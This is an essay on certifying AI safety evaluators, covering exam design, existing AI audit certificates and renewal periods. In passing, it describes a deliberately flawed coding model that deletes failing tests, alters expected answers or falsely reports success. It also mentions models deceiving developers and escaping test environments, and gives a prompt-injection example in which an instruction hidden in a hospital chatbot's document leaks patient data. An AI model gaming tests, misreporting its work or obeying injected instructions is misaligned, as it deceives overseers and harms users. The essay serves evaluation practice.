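A practical exam has to cover several problems to be reliable, but candidates also need time to investigate. One solution is to combine eight half-hour stations with one three-hour task.

In the longer task, the candidate tests an openly available model that the examiners have trained to misbehave in a particular situation. For example, when the model has permission to edit the tests that check its code, it deletes a failing test in 10% of jobs instead of fixing the problem. The candidate knows the model is meant to work as a coding agent. She has three hours and 150 runs to find out whether a company could safely let it work overnight.

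Finding the flaw depends partly on luck. A candidate who tries the right situation ten times has a 65% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, and she needs 29 tries for a 95% chance. The examiners should therefore give most of the marks for the search. They should check whether she tried different permissions, read the transcripts of jobs that appeared to succeed and, if she found nothing, said what rate of misbehaviour her runs could rule out. Some candidates should also get a model without the flaw, or people will learn to report one whatever they see.

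The examiners can also test whether candidates work safely by leaving a route from the test environment to a dummy server outside it. A candidate who starts the model without checking for such a route would fail the safety part, even if she later found the flaw.

One of the shorter stations could use a flawed test report. The candidate reads four pages by a fictional team, which concludes that a model "poses no meaningful cyber risk". The examiners have planted five faults:

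- the team tested a version from two weeks before the release;
- it gave the model a single attempt at each task;
- it counted 22 refusals as evidence that the model lacked the ability;
- an AI judge marked the answers, and nobody checked a sample;
- every task involved websites, but the conclusion covers all cyberattacks.

The report also contains two sound choices that look odd, one of which is leaving out four tasks because their solutions were online. Candidates who criticise everything lose marks for criticising these choices. At the end, each candidate rewrites the report's conclusion so that the evidence supports it. Two examiners mark the rewrite on its overall quality, because candidates would soon memorise a checklist.

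### Testing people who don't know they are being tested

Even a good practical examination measures only what candidates can do when tested, the "shows how" level of competence. AI evaluators, like AI models, may behave better when they know someone is testing them. Forensic laboratories have the same problem with their analysts, and some address it with blind proficiency tests. A manager takes a fingerprint from a known person, presents it as evidence from an invented burglary and sends it in with the ordinary work. The manager then compares the analyst's conclusion with the truth.

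Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI evaluators. Where feasible, the organisers would include test cases in routine work, to show whether the skill an evaluator showed in a formal test carries over to it. They would follow ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard that covers the competence and impartiality of bodies that run proficiency tests.

A complete blind evaluation would be hard to arrange. A developer would have to give an evaluation firm a doctored model as if it were real, and the firm would spend a week of scarce staff time on it. Someone would also have to intervene before the team warned a government about a danger that didn't exist. A credentialing body might manage one or two of these a year for the whole profession.

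Planted transcripts are much cheaper. Airport scanners already show security staff X-rays of real luggage with false images of weapons added. A firm could similarly add a few records of known sabotage or cheating to the thousands that an evaluator reviews, then remove them before anyone calculates the results. This tests only how well she reads transcripts, but that is the task where she is most likely to get tired and careless.

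A small number of planted transcripts limits what an organiser can conclude about one evaluator. If she catches seven of ten, her real detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. If she catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. The certifying body should use early results to help people improve, and wait until it has a year of results before questioning anyone's certificate.

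### Whether candidates may use AI

AI evaluators use AI to write code, sort transcripts and draft reports, so an examination that bans it would test a way of working that hardly anyone follows. But if candidates could use AI on every part of the examination, some might pass because of the AI's ability rather than their own.

The written paper should stay closed, with no AI assistants allowed. Suppose judges expect a borderline candidate with an AI assistant to answer 47 of the 50 questions correctly. That is only three short of a perfect score, so with a standard error near 2.5 questions, examiners couldn't distinguish her from an expert. A short supervised paper without AI also checks that candidates know enough to notice when an assistant is wrong.

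In the practical part, the body could give every candidate the same AI assistant and log what they ask it. Letting candidates bring their own would favour those whose employers pay for the best models. The assistant should come from a different developer than the model under test, since two models from one company may miss the same problems. Before each sitting, the examiners should have the assistant attempt every task alone. If it finds the planted flaw and writes a sound conclusion, they should replace the task.

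Examiners could then question each candidate for ten minutes about two or three decisions in her log, such as why she stopped after 40 runs or why she accepted the assistant's count of refusals. Ten minutes is enough to find out whether she understands the work submitted under her name, but not enough to grade her. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* finds that oral examinations need six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80.

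In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025), the National Commission for Certifying Agencies lets accredited programmes use AI to draft examination questions, but experts must review everything the AI produces. AI may not replace the judgement of the panels that write questions and set pass marks, and programmes must keep confidential questions out of outside models.

### How quickly questions go stale

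An exam question stops being useful when the field moves on or when candidates share it, and these problems need different remedies. The answer to a question about how many clean runs rule out a given rate of misbehaviour will still be correct in 20 years, but the question may leak within weeks. A question about the best way to give a model more tools could be out of date before anyone leaks it.

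There are no good figures on how fast exam questions go out of date in AI evaluation. If a fifth of them did so every six months, 32 of the original 50 would be left after a year, and the body would have to write 18 new ones to keep a single exam paper in use. It would also struggle to test the new questions. When 50 people answer a question and 70% get it right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the question is harder than the one it replaces.

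Reusing some old questions in each new exam helps examiners compare difficulty from year to year and detect leaks. If candidates do as well on the old questions as last year's group did, examiners can treat the two groups as similar and compare the difficulty of the new questions with last year's. If scores on the old questions jump from 68% to 80% while scores on the new ones stay at 68%, somebody has probably shared the old questions.

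Models with planted flaws are the most expensive examination material to replace after a leak. A model that costs $20,000 to build adds $100 to each candidate's fee if the flaw stays secret for 200 candidates, but $500 if it leaks after 40. Examiners can get more use out of that money by varying the flaw, so that one version deletes failing tests, another changes the expected answers and a third reports success without running anything. Candidates who have heard about the examination would know roughly what kind of flaw to expect, but they would know that in a real evaluation of a coding agent too.

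Certifying bodies could also share the cost of an examination. Van der Vleuten and colleagues call the failure to share test material one of the biggest wastes of money in education, and describe five Dutch medical schools that write and run a test together. A British and an American body for AI evaluators could do the same, as long as both held the examination on the same day so that candidates in one country couldn't pass the questions to candidates in the other.

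## Judging the AI audit and safety certificates already on sale

A company that wants an AI system tested can already choose among "lead auditors" and "trusted AI safety experts". Some worked for five years before they qualified, and others passed an unsupervised open-book exam. None had to test an AI model to earn the title. The issuers publish enough about their certificates for a buyer to tell the certificates apart.

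### Five things to check

1. What work does the certificate cover? The title is a poor guide, so read the list of examination topics.
2. What does a candidate need before applying? If the issuer asks for experience, check whether it has to be in the same kind of work and whether anyone confirms it.
3. What does the candidate do in the examination? Check whether it includes practical work and whether anyone supervises.
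4. How long does the certificate last? One without an expiry date may describe what the holder knew several models ago.
5. Who checks the issuer? An accreditor may have assessed it against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. Accreditation covers named certificates, so look for the exact title on the accreditor's list.

An issuer that doesn't advertise an answer may still have a good one, so a buyer should ask before ruling the certificate out.

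### What the certificates cover

Two companies, PECB and Certiprof, certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that the organisation uses to control its AI.

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* divides the audit into two stages. The auditor first reviews the organisation's documents, then interviews staff, watches them work and samples records to find out what they actually do. She reports any failure to meet a requirement and later checks whether the organisation has fixed it. An organisation that passes can get its own certificate from a body such as BSI. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) has accredited BSI for this work, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification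 body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets extra requirements for bodies that issue these certificates.

An auditor can complete a sound ISO/IEC 42001 audit without ever running a model. Suppose a developer's policy requires a biology test before every release. The auditor picks three of last year's releases, finds a signed test report for each and interviews the manager who approved them. She can properly conclude that the developer followed its policy, and she doesn't have to find out whether the testers tried hard enough. PECB does include "technical verification" among the ways to collect evidence, and an audit team can bring in a technical expert.

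ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Its exam covers AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), and auditing tools and techniques (21%). Of the 23 tasks in the exam outline, 21 begin with "evaluate", but most concern an organisation's own arrangements, such as its programmes for privacy, incidents and suppliers. One task involves evaluating algorithms and models to confirm that they fit the organisation's business objectives, policies and procedures.

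The engineering association IEEE teaches candidates for its CertifAIEd certificate to assess AI products for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. A holder might examine whether a recruitment tool treats men and women differently. This work is closer to testing a system's behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but it has little to do with biological weapons or sabotage. IEEE aims the certificate at HR staff, insurance underwriters and legislators as well as developers.

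The Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Northeastern University. Its title is the closest to the job of an AI safety evaluator. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* lists ten modules, on subjects such as cloud security, data privacy and compliance. Only one, an introduction, has "safety" in its title. The course is mainly about how a company can use AI securely and responsibly.

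### The same title for different experience

PECB has four grades of ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, and PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* gives the requirements for each:

- a Provisional Auditor needs no experience;
- an Auditor needs two years' work, including one in AI, and 200 hours of audits;
- a Lead Auditor needs five years' work, including two in AI, and 300 hours of audits;
- a Senior Lead Auditor needs ten years' work, including seven in AI, and 1,000 hours of audits.

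Candidates for all four grades take the same examination and sign the same code of ethics, so only experience separates the grades. PECB checks that experience through a CV and two references. Activities that count towards the required hours include planning audits, drafting reports and leading a team. None of these involves running a model, so someone could reach the top grade without ever running one.

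PECB's documents also differ on what the 300 hours must contain. PECB asks for audits of AI management systems on its Lead Auditor badge page, but the scheme document doesn't specify AI. A buyer should ask which rule applied to the person she wants to hire, because the looser one could admit someone who has only audited factory quality control.

PECB's lowest grade is Provisional Auditor, which a candidate can receive immediately after passing an examination on the last day of a five-day course. Yet PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor* describes the holder as having "the necessary expertise to audit" AI management systems. The title is at least honest, as long as employers keep the word "Provisional".

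Certiprof's certificate has the same title as PECB's third grade. Certiprof named no experience requirement when it announced the certificate, which it called "highly accessible yet structurally rigorous". Two job applicants could therefore both call themselves ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditors even if one has 300 hours of audits and the other has none.

ISACA's entry rule is stricter than Certiprof's, but it would exclude many people who test models. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, applicants must either hold its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification or work in IT audit or advisory roles and hold certain accountancy or internal audit qualifications. A virologist without these qualifications couldn't apply, even after spending three years eliciting dangerous knowledge from models. IEEE requires a year of using AI at work, which many office workers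 could now show.

Anyone may take the Cloud Security Alliance's course and examination. The certificate's title includes the word "Expert", but the alliance lists its level as "Foundational" on the badge page.

### What candidates do in the examination

PECB, ISACA, Certiprof and the Cloud Security Alliance all use multiple-choice exams. PECB's has 80 questions, lasts three hours and requires 70% to pass. It is open-book, according to OffSeq, which sells the training. Auditors can look up the standard at work, so the open-book format isn't a weakness in itself. PECB also classes 55% of its questions as tests of evaluation, and a good case question can test judgement. But candidates still choose from answers someone else has written, whereas in a real evaluation they would have to identify possible faults themselves.

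Candidates taking ISACA's exam have two and a half hours to answer 90 questions, under supervision and without reference materials. "Testing techniques for AI solutions" is one of seven topics in the section on AI operations. If ISACA spread that section's questions evenly across the seven topics, about six of the 90 would cover testing techniques. ISACA counts only the total number of correct answers, so a candidate could probably get all six wrong and still pass.

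Certiprof's exam allows 60 minutes for 40 questions, an average of 90 seconds each. Certiprof advertises the ability to "cross-examine technical datasets", but a candidate could hardly examine a dataset in that time.

The Cloud Security Alliance's examination has 60 questions, six for each module, and a pass mark of 80%. It is online, open-book and unsupervised, according to *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025). Candidates have two hours and two attempts. A candidate could give every question to a chatbot without being noticed, so a pass is weak evidence of what she knows. An honest candidate could also get all six questions on the security and safety module wrong and still pass by answering 48 of the other 54 correctly.

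EC-Council's certificate for governance auditors is an exception because it includes a practical audit, though candidates don't test a model.

### Expiry dates and outside checks

PECB and IEEE certificates last three years. To renew, a PECB Lead Auditor must report 90 hours of audits, training or similar activity, but a Provisional Auditor doesn't have to report any. ISACA requires continuing education of certificate holders, but people can apply for the certificate up to five years after passing the examination. Someone who passed in 2026 could therefore become certified in 2031 based on what she knew in 2026. Certiprof and the Cloud Security Alliance advertise no expiry date for their certificates.

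PECB has the strongest outside check. PECB (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 it became the first body UKAS accredited to certify people for ISO/IEC 42001 work. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists the Lead Auditor certificate and a related one for people who set up AI management systems. It doesn't list the Provisional Auditor certificate, but PECB displays its UKAS accreditation number on that certificate's badge page, so a buyer could easily assume the accreditation covers it.

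The wording of PECB's announcement could also mislead a buyer. PECB described the accreditation as covering people "implementing and auditing AI systems", while UKAS uses the heading "artificial intelligence management". Leaving out "management" makes it sound as if a certificate holder can examine the AI itself.

ISACA has outside accreditation for four older certificates, including CISA. Its 2025 candidate guide doesn't include Advanced in AI Audit among them.

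### CREST accredits firms to test AI

CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity firms. In summer 2026 it introduced two AI accreditations that buyers could easily confuse. The one introduced in July covers how a firm uses AI in its own penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes the July standards as optional additions for firms that want to show they use AI responsibly. Ten firms had this accreditation by early September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

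The August accreditation, Security Testing of AI, is for firms that test their clients' AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, its testers' competence, its methods and tools, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must already have CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Firms must renew that accreditation every year, according to Abacus (2026), an accredited firm whose own assessment ran from October to February.

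CREST expects these firms to test the whole system around a model, including its data sources, memory and tools. For example, if a hospital's chatbot reads uploaded documents and can look up appointments, a tester might hide an instruction in a document telling the chatbot to reveal another patient's appointment. This attack is known as prompt injection. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* points out that conventional penetration testers may never have encountered such attacks.

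Security Testing of AI is the closest of these schemes to an AI safety evaluator's work. But a security tester mainly asks what an attacker could make the system do, while a safety evaluator also asks whether the model would deceive its developer with no attacker involved. CREST examines individual penetration testers, according to Counter Terror Business' *CREST*, but both of its AI accreditations are for firms, so the buyer still has to ask who will do the work and what that person has tested before.

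### The schemes compared

| Credential | What it covers | What is needed to enter | Examination | How long it lasts | Outside check on the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECB Provisional Auditor | How an organisation manages AI | No experience | 80 multiple-choice questions in 3 hours | 3 years | Not on the UKAS schedule |
| PECB Lead Auditor | How an organisation manages AI | 5 years' work, 2 of them in AI, and 300 audit hours | Same as for Provisional Auditor | 3 years | UKAS |
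| Certiprof Lead Auditor | How an organisation manages AI | None advertised | 40 multiple-choice questions in 1 hour | No expiry advertised | None advertised |
| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | AI governance, operations and audit methods | CISA or another listed qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | Continuing education required | None listed for this certificate |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethics of AI products | 1 year of using AI at work | Examination after a course | 3 years | None advertised |
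| Cloud Security Alliance Trusted AI Safety Expert | Secure and responsible use of AI | None | 60 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours, unsupervised | No expiry advertised | None advertised |
| CREST Security Testing of AI (firms only) | Security of whole AI systems | Penetration testing accreditation, or an application for it | CREST assesses the firm | Underlying accreditation renewed every year | None advertised |

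### The competences that nobody examines

The example blueprint for people who test frontier models has seven competences, and the certificates for individuals do best on ethics and reporting. PECB's topics include situations that would discredit an auditor, how to evaluate evidence and how to draft conclusions. ISACA also covers evidence and reports. IEEE concentrates on the ethics of the product rather than the conduct of the evaluator, such as what she should do when a client asks her to remove a finding.

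The certificates partly cover threat modelling and statistics. ISACA and the Cloud Security Alliance teach the kinds of threat AI systems face, though knowing a list of threats is easier than working out which ones matter for an unfamiliar model. PECB and ISACA cover audit sampling, and an auditor who understands how many records to check should find it fairly easy to learn how many clean runs would rule out a given rate of misbehaviour.

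The certificates for individuals barely cover test design, apart from ISACA's topic on testing techniques. CREST assesses a firm's testing methods, but that doesn't show which of the firm's staff could design a test.

Elicitation and safe test operation together make up 35% of the example blueprint, but no issuer lists either as an examination topic for individuals. A CREST-accredited firm probably has people who know how to keep a test within agreed limits, since penetration testers may attack only what the client has authorised. But the firm's accreditation is only indirect evidence about any one tester, and it doesn't show that she can elicit capabilities that a model doesn't readily show.

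The existing certificates are enough for some jobs. A hospital that wants to know whether a supplier manages its AI properly could reasonably hire a PECB Lead Auditor or someone with ISACA's certificate. If it is worried about hackers, it should look for a firm with CREST's August accreditation. But a developer that needs to know whether its model could help make a pathogen would learn more from a candidate's past transcripts and reports than from any of these certificates.

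### The issuers' case

Most of the issuers don't claim to certify people who test frontier models, and the work their certificates cover does need competent people. PECB argues that boards, regulators and customers want evidence that the people who design and audit AI systems are competent. Its chief operating officer, Artan Mustafa, says the hard questions have moved "out of the lab and into governance and audit". Theimer, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, says most professionals who work with AI have no structured training in using it safely.

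They have a point, because most organisations buy AI models instead of building them. A bank is more likely to get into trouble because nobody recorded which AI tools its staff use, or who may switch one off, than because it misjudged a model's knowledge of virology. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor should notice both gaps. Governance audits could also help at frontier developers. Before the 2026 incidents in which models escaped from tests, an auditor could have asked who had to confirm that each test environment was sealed off, and asked to see the record of those confirmations.

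A certificate in governance audit can therefore set a useful minimum for that work, and issuers could build on it. PECB already has an analysis of the auditor's job, a way to check references, and rules for suspending and withdrawing certificates, all of which a new certifying body would have to create. ISACA's certificate is an addition to older qualifications. CREST published its research on AI in penetration testing in March 2026 and was accrediting firms to test AI by August, which suggests an established body can add a specialty within months.

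To certify AI safety evaluators, PECB or ISACA would need practical tasks on live models, not just another multiple-choice exam, and examiners who can judge elicitation. They would also have to change their entry rules, since PECB counts only audit hours and ISACA's rules would exclude the virologist. CREST may need to change the least, because it already examines individual penetration testers and now has a standard for testing AI.

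## Renewing the credential in a field that changes within months

A certificate shows that someone was competent when she passed. The certifying body has to decide how long the certificate stays valid and what she must do to renew it. Certificates in medicine and psychology last for years because most of what a doctor or psychologist knows stays true for that long, but some of what an AI evaluator knows goes out of date sooner.

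### Four ways to renew

The simplest renewal method is to count hours of courses, conferences and reading. The hours show that an evaluator came across new material but rarely that she learned it, because many providers record only attendance. She also usually picks the courses, and people are poor judges of what they need to learn. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Rottman, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) reports that the weakest performers in a field judge themselves least accurately and tend to overestimate what they know. An AI evaluator who is careless about sealing off her tests is therefore unlikely to sign up for a course on it.

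A repeat examination tests everyone on the subjects they would rather avoid. But candidates can cram for it and then forget the material. They also don't usually find out which questions they got wrong, so they may go back to work still believing their wrong answers.

Frequent short questions spread the examination over the whole renewal cycle. The certificate holder answers a few every quarter and immediately sees each correct answer with an explanation. The certifying body adds up her scores over several years. Recalling a fact strengthens the memory of it, especially with feedback and with gaps between attempts. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge in their review that most of the evidence for this comes from novices learning simpler material over much shorter periods. Medical boards that were introducing such questions commissioned the review.

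The fourth method is to review actual work, either by reading the records of real cases or by comparing a practitioner's results with those of her colleagues. This gives the best evidence of how she works, but it takes the most time from skilled assessors, and someone other than the practitioner has to choose the cases. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that whoever oversees IVOs should examine some evaluations at random, some because the stakes were high and some because of credible complaints. An assessor could choose an individual evaluator's work in the same way.

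### How doctors and psychologists renew

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) used to certify doctors for life. In 1990 it moved to a ten-year examination because medicine was changing so quickly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM*. Other specialty boards introduced examinations too, usually every six to ten years. The anaesthesiologists' board began trialling short questions in 2014, and by mid-2020 all 24 boards in the American Board of Medical Specialties had announced programmes that combine frequent assessment with feedback.

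ABIM launched its version in 2022. It offers 30 questions a quarter, or 600 over five years, and doctors must open at least 500 of them, according to ABIM's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment*. They can answer at home and look things up. On average they spend less than two minutes on a question and less than an hour a quarter, ABIM reports. At the end of the five years, the board decides whether they have passed. Those who fail must pass the ten-year examination the following year to stay certified.

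More than 20,000 doctors had enrolled in the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment in 2025 by early May, according to Almanac's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Updates* (2025). MDedge reports that some doctors still prefer the ten-year examination, although studying for it can take months.

British doctors renew their licence every five years, and most take no examination to do so. The General Medical Council (GMC) introduced this process, called revalidation, in 2012. Each year a doctor discusses her work with an appraiser, usually another doctor. They go through her training, complaints, serious incidents and attempts to improve her practice, and at least once in five years they look at feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor, usually at her employer, then recommends that the GMC renew her licence or postpone the decision.

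Revalidation is based on doctors' real work, but they collect much of the evidence themselves. In an evaluation for the GMC published in 2018, only about four in ten doctors said they had changed anything because of their latest appraisal.

Psychologists mostly renew their licenses by counting hours of professional development. California requires 36 hours every two years, and since 2023 it has let them count activities such as consulting colleagues and monitoring their patients' results. Britain's Health and Care Professions Council sets no number of hours. It renews psychologists' registration every two years and audits a random 2.5% of them, who must show how their learning has improved their work. Over ten renewals in 20 years, a psychologist has a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of being audited at least once.

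### Whether recertification improves care

Doctors certified just before ABIM stopped issuing lifelong certificates never had to recertify, so researchers could compare them with doctors certified just after the change. In December 2014, the medical journal JAMA published two studies that made this comparison.

Bradley Gray of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) and several colleagues compared 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with 974 certified in 1989, who didn't. They followed the doctors' older patients before and after the first group's recertification deadline. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Costs grew less for patients of doctors who had to recertify, by $167 per patient a year, or about 2.5%.

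The other study, by Hayes and colleagues, covered 105 doctors at four veterans' hospitals, 71 with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifelong ones. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups on ten measures of care for about 68,000 patients, such as cancer screening and control of blood pressure. The hospitals remind doctors about much of this care automatically, which could have hidden a difference, and 34 doctors is a small group.

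Newer work is more favourable, but it doesn't establish whether recertification caused the benefit. In a 2018 study, Gray's team found that the share of diabetic patients who had regular blood-sugar tests was about four percentage points higher if their doctor had kept up certification. Those doctors may have been more conscientious to begin with.

ABIM's researchers have also surveyed doctors who answer the quarterly questions. In *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026) report replies from 1,015 of 1,649 endocrinologists. Of those who replied, 95% said they had learned something, and 54% of those who treat patients said they had changed their care or planned to. Feedback prompted 77% of the doctors with the lowest scores to study further, compared with 60% of those with the highest. But the doctors with low scores were no more likely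 to report changing their care, and the researchers could not check whether any of the changes happened.

Gray and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which hospital patients were less likely to die or be readmitted if their doctor had scored well on the quarterly questions. This suggests the scores measure something that matters to patients, but it doesn't show that answering the questions made anyone a better doctor.

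The American Board of Internal Medicine lets doctors use AI tools while they answer its quarterly questions, and Gray and colleagues concede that some may do well without learning the material. This would be a serious weakness in a credential for AI evaluators. A certifying body could still use quarterly questions to teach, but it should base renewal on supervised tests and reviewed work.

### The revolt over cost and burden

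In 2014 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) added annual fees, continuous education and more frequent assessments to its requirements. Cardiologists circulated petitions that gathered more than 22,000 signatures, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. The doctors objected that the programme wasted their time and that little evidence showed it worked. Its supporters pointed to patient safety and the link between doctors' knowledge and their patients' results.

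ABIM apologised in February 2015 and suspended several requirements. Later that year, researchers estimated that the programme would cost the average internist about $23,600 over ten years, with doctors' time making up about 90% of the total cost. Some doctors founded a rival board that renews certificates based on course hours, without an examination. In 2016, Oklahoma passed a law against making recertification a condition of a medical licence. Texas followed in 2017 with a law that stops many hospitals and insurers from penalising doctors who don't take part.

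ABIM survived the revolt partly because many hospitals and insurers still expected certification. Hardly any buyers yet ask for a certificate in AI evaluation, so evaluators who resented the renewal rules could let their certificates lapse. A new body therefore has to keep the burden of renewal low from the start and let people renew through work they already do.

### What ten doublings would mean

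METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

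If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would double ten times during the term of a three-year certificate. By the time the certificate expired, models could complete tasks about a thousand times as long as when the holder earned it.

Small errors in the doubling time greatly change the projected growth over three years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would still give growth of between 550-fold and 2,200-fold. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which alone would raise the three-year growth from about 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold.

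The trend may not last three years either. If the horizon grew a thousandfold from 27 hours, a model could complete tasks that take a person about 14 years of full-time work, and nobody could build a test to confirm it.

Models are also less capable in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate, it would have grown almost fourfold.

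Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between METR's trend and real work is widening. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend would suggest. Naam makes a good case against treating 27 hours as a measure of what models can do in an office. But even if task length doubled only every seven months, it would double five times in three years, a 32-fold increase. A three-year term would still be too long for anyone whose certificate depends on knowing how current models behave.

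### Which knowledge goes out of date

A thousandfold increase in task length affects the tests more than the usefulness of an evaluator's knowledge. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build harder ones. When it revised the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. An evaluator who had learned the old figures would have underestimated how fast models were improving.

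Benchmarks become too easy in a similar way. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, according to Understanding AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Someone who qualified in early 2025 might have learned to treat 40% as alarming.

Longer tasks also change how evaluators work. Three people can each complete a one-hour task in a morning, which gives the evaluator a human result to compare with the model's. For a 27-hour task, the same three people would need 81 hours in total. ErnestScribbler notes that METR has had to estimate the human time for some tasks because nobody who tried them succeeded. An evaluator who learned on short tasks may never have had to judge such an estimate.

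Knowledge of statistics and ethics lasts much longer. The calculation for clean runs stays the same as models become more capable, and an evaluator should respond to a developer's request to remove a finding just as they would have in 2023. In the example blueprint, elicitation and safe test operation account for 35% of the marks and probably go out of date fastest. Most of the other 65% should remain useful for years, although evaluators will need new examples of threats and test designs.

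The part of a certificate that covers slow-changing knowledge still needs an expiry date, because people can forget things that haven't changed. *Medical knowledge decline* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used American physician assistants' scores at certification and six years later to test whether people lose knowledge that their daily work doesn't require. If they do, an evaluator who spends three years reading transcripts may forget how to design a test.

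### A core, yearly endorsements and triggered updates

A certifying body could set a separate renewal period for each kind of knowledge. In the scheme below, everyone who designs tests or signs reports holds the core certificate and an endorsement in current methods. Evaluators who specialise in biosecurity or cybersecurity also hold an endorsement in that subject.

| Part | What it covers | Term | How to renew it |
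|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Statistics, principles of test design, interpretation, reporting and ethics | Five years | A short supervised paper without AI, with quarterly practice questions in between |
| Current methods | Elicitation and safe test operation | One year | A review of a recent evaluation that the assessor chooses, or a practical task on a current model |
| Subject endorsement | Threats, tests and tools in biosecurity or cybersecurity | One year | The same review, with an assessor who knows the subject |
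| Triggered update | A new kind of system, or a newly discovered danger in testing | 90 days to complete | Half a day of instruction and a practical task |

The one-year term is a compromise. At METR's rate, task length grows about tenfold in 12 months, which seems like a lot of change for one certificate to cover. But a specialist may lead only a few biosecurity evaluations a year, so a six-month endorsement would sometimes expire before an assessor had anything to review. Triggered updates cover changes that can't wait for the yearly renewal.

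The credentialing body should require an update when a competent evaluator using existing methods would probably reach a wrong conclusion or put outsiders at risk, not because a model scores higher on a benchmark. Giving chatbots tools and letting them work unsupervised would have met this test, as would the July 2026 disclosure that models had escaped from a test environment.

Suppose an evaluator earns her certificate and cybersecurity endorsement in January 2027, and in September a developer announces a model that keeps learning from every conversation. She has always started each run with a fresh copy so that one run couldn't affect the next. But customers will use copies that have been learning for months, and those may behave very differently from a fresh one. If she lets a copy learn during the test, its runs are no longer independent. Her usual calculation from the number of clean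 runs assumes independence, so it no longer applies.

The certifying body's panel announces an update two weeks later. The evaluator may keep signing reports about other models, but from December she needs the update to sign a report about a model that learns. Until then, she may sign such a report only if a lead evaluator from another firm has reviewed the plan and she states in the report that she hasn't completed the update. Without this exception, nobody could evaluate the first such model. In January 2028, an assessor picks one of her evaluations from the past year and uses it to renew both her endorsements. Her core certificate runs until 2032.

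The scheme would take about 12 hours of her time in a year with one update: less than an hour a quarter on practice questions, half a day with the assessor and half a day on the update. PECB's Lead Auditors have to report an average of 30 hours a year. If 120 people held endorsements and two assessors each spent four hours on every review, the reviews would take 960 hours a year, or just over half of one full-time job. A three-year term would cut that to 320 hours a year, so annual reviews would require the certifying body to find about 640 more hours of scarce expert time each year.

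### Two- and three-year certificates

Kalkar and colleagues propose periodic recertification for AI evaluators, citing the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose information privacy certificate must be renewed every two years. IEEE's certification in AI ethics lasts three years, and IEEE charges $299 for a repeat examination.

| Term | Who uses it | Doublings at METR's rate | Increase in task length |
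|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Endorsements in the example scheme | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 2 years | Privacy professionals | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 3 years | IEEE and PECB | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 5 years | ABIM, British doctors and the core in the example scheme | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

A term of two or three years can suit privacy or governance work, because legislators and standards bodies usually announce changes well in advance. A single two-year term for AI evaluators would be simpler than the split scheme and easier for buyers to understand. But it would make evaluators retake statistics more often than they need to, and it would let someone sign a report in late 2028 using elicitation skills they last demonstrated in 2026.

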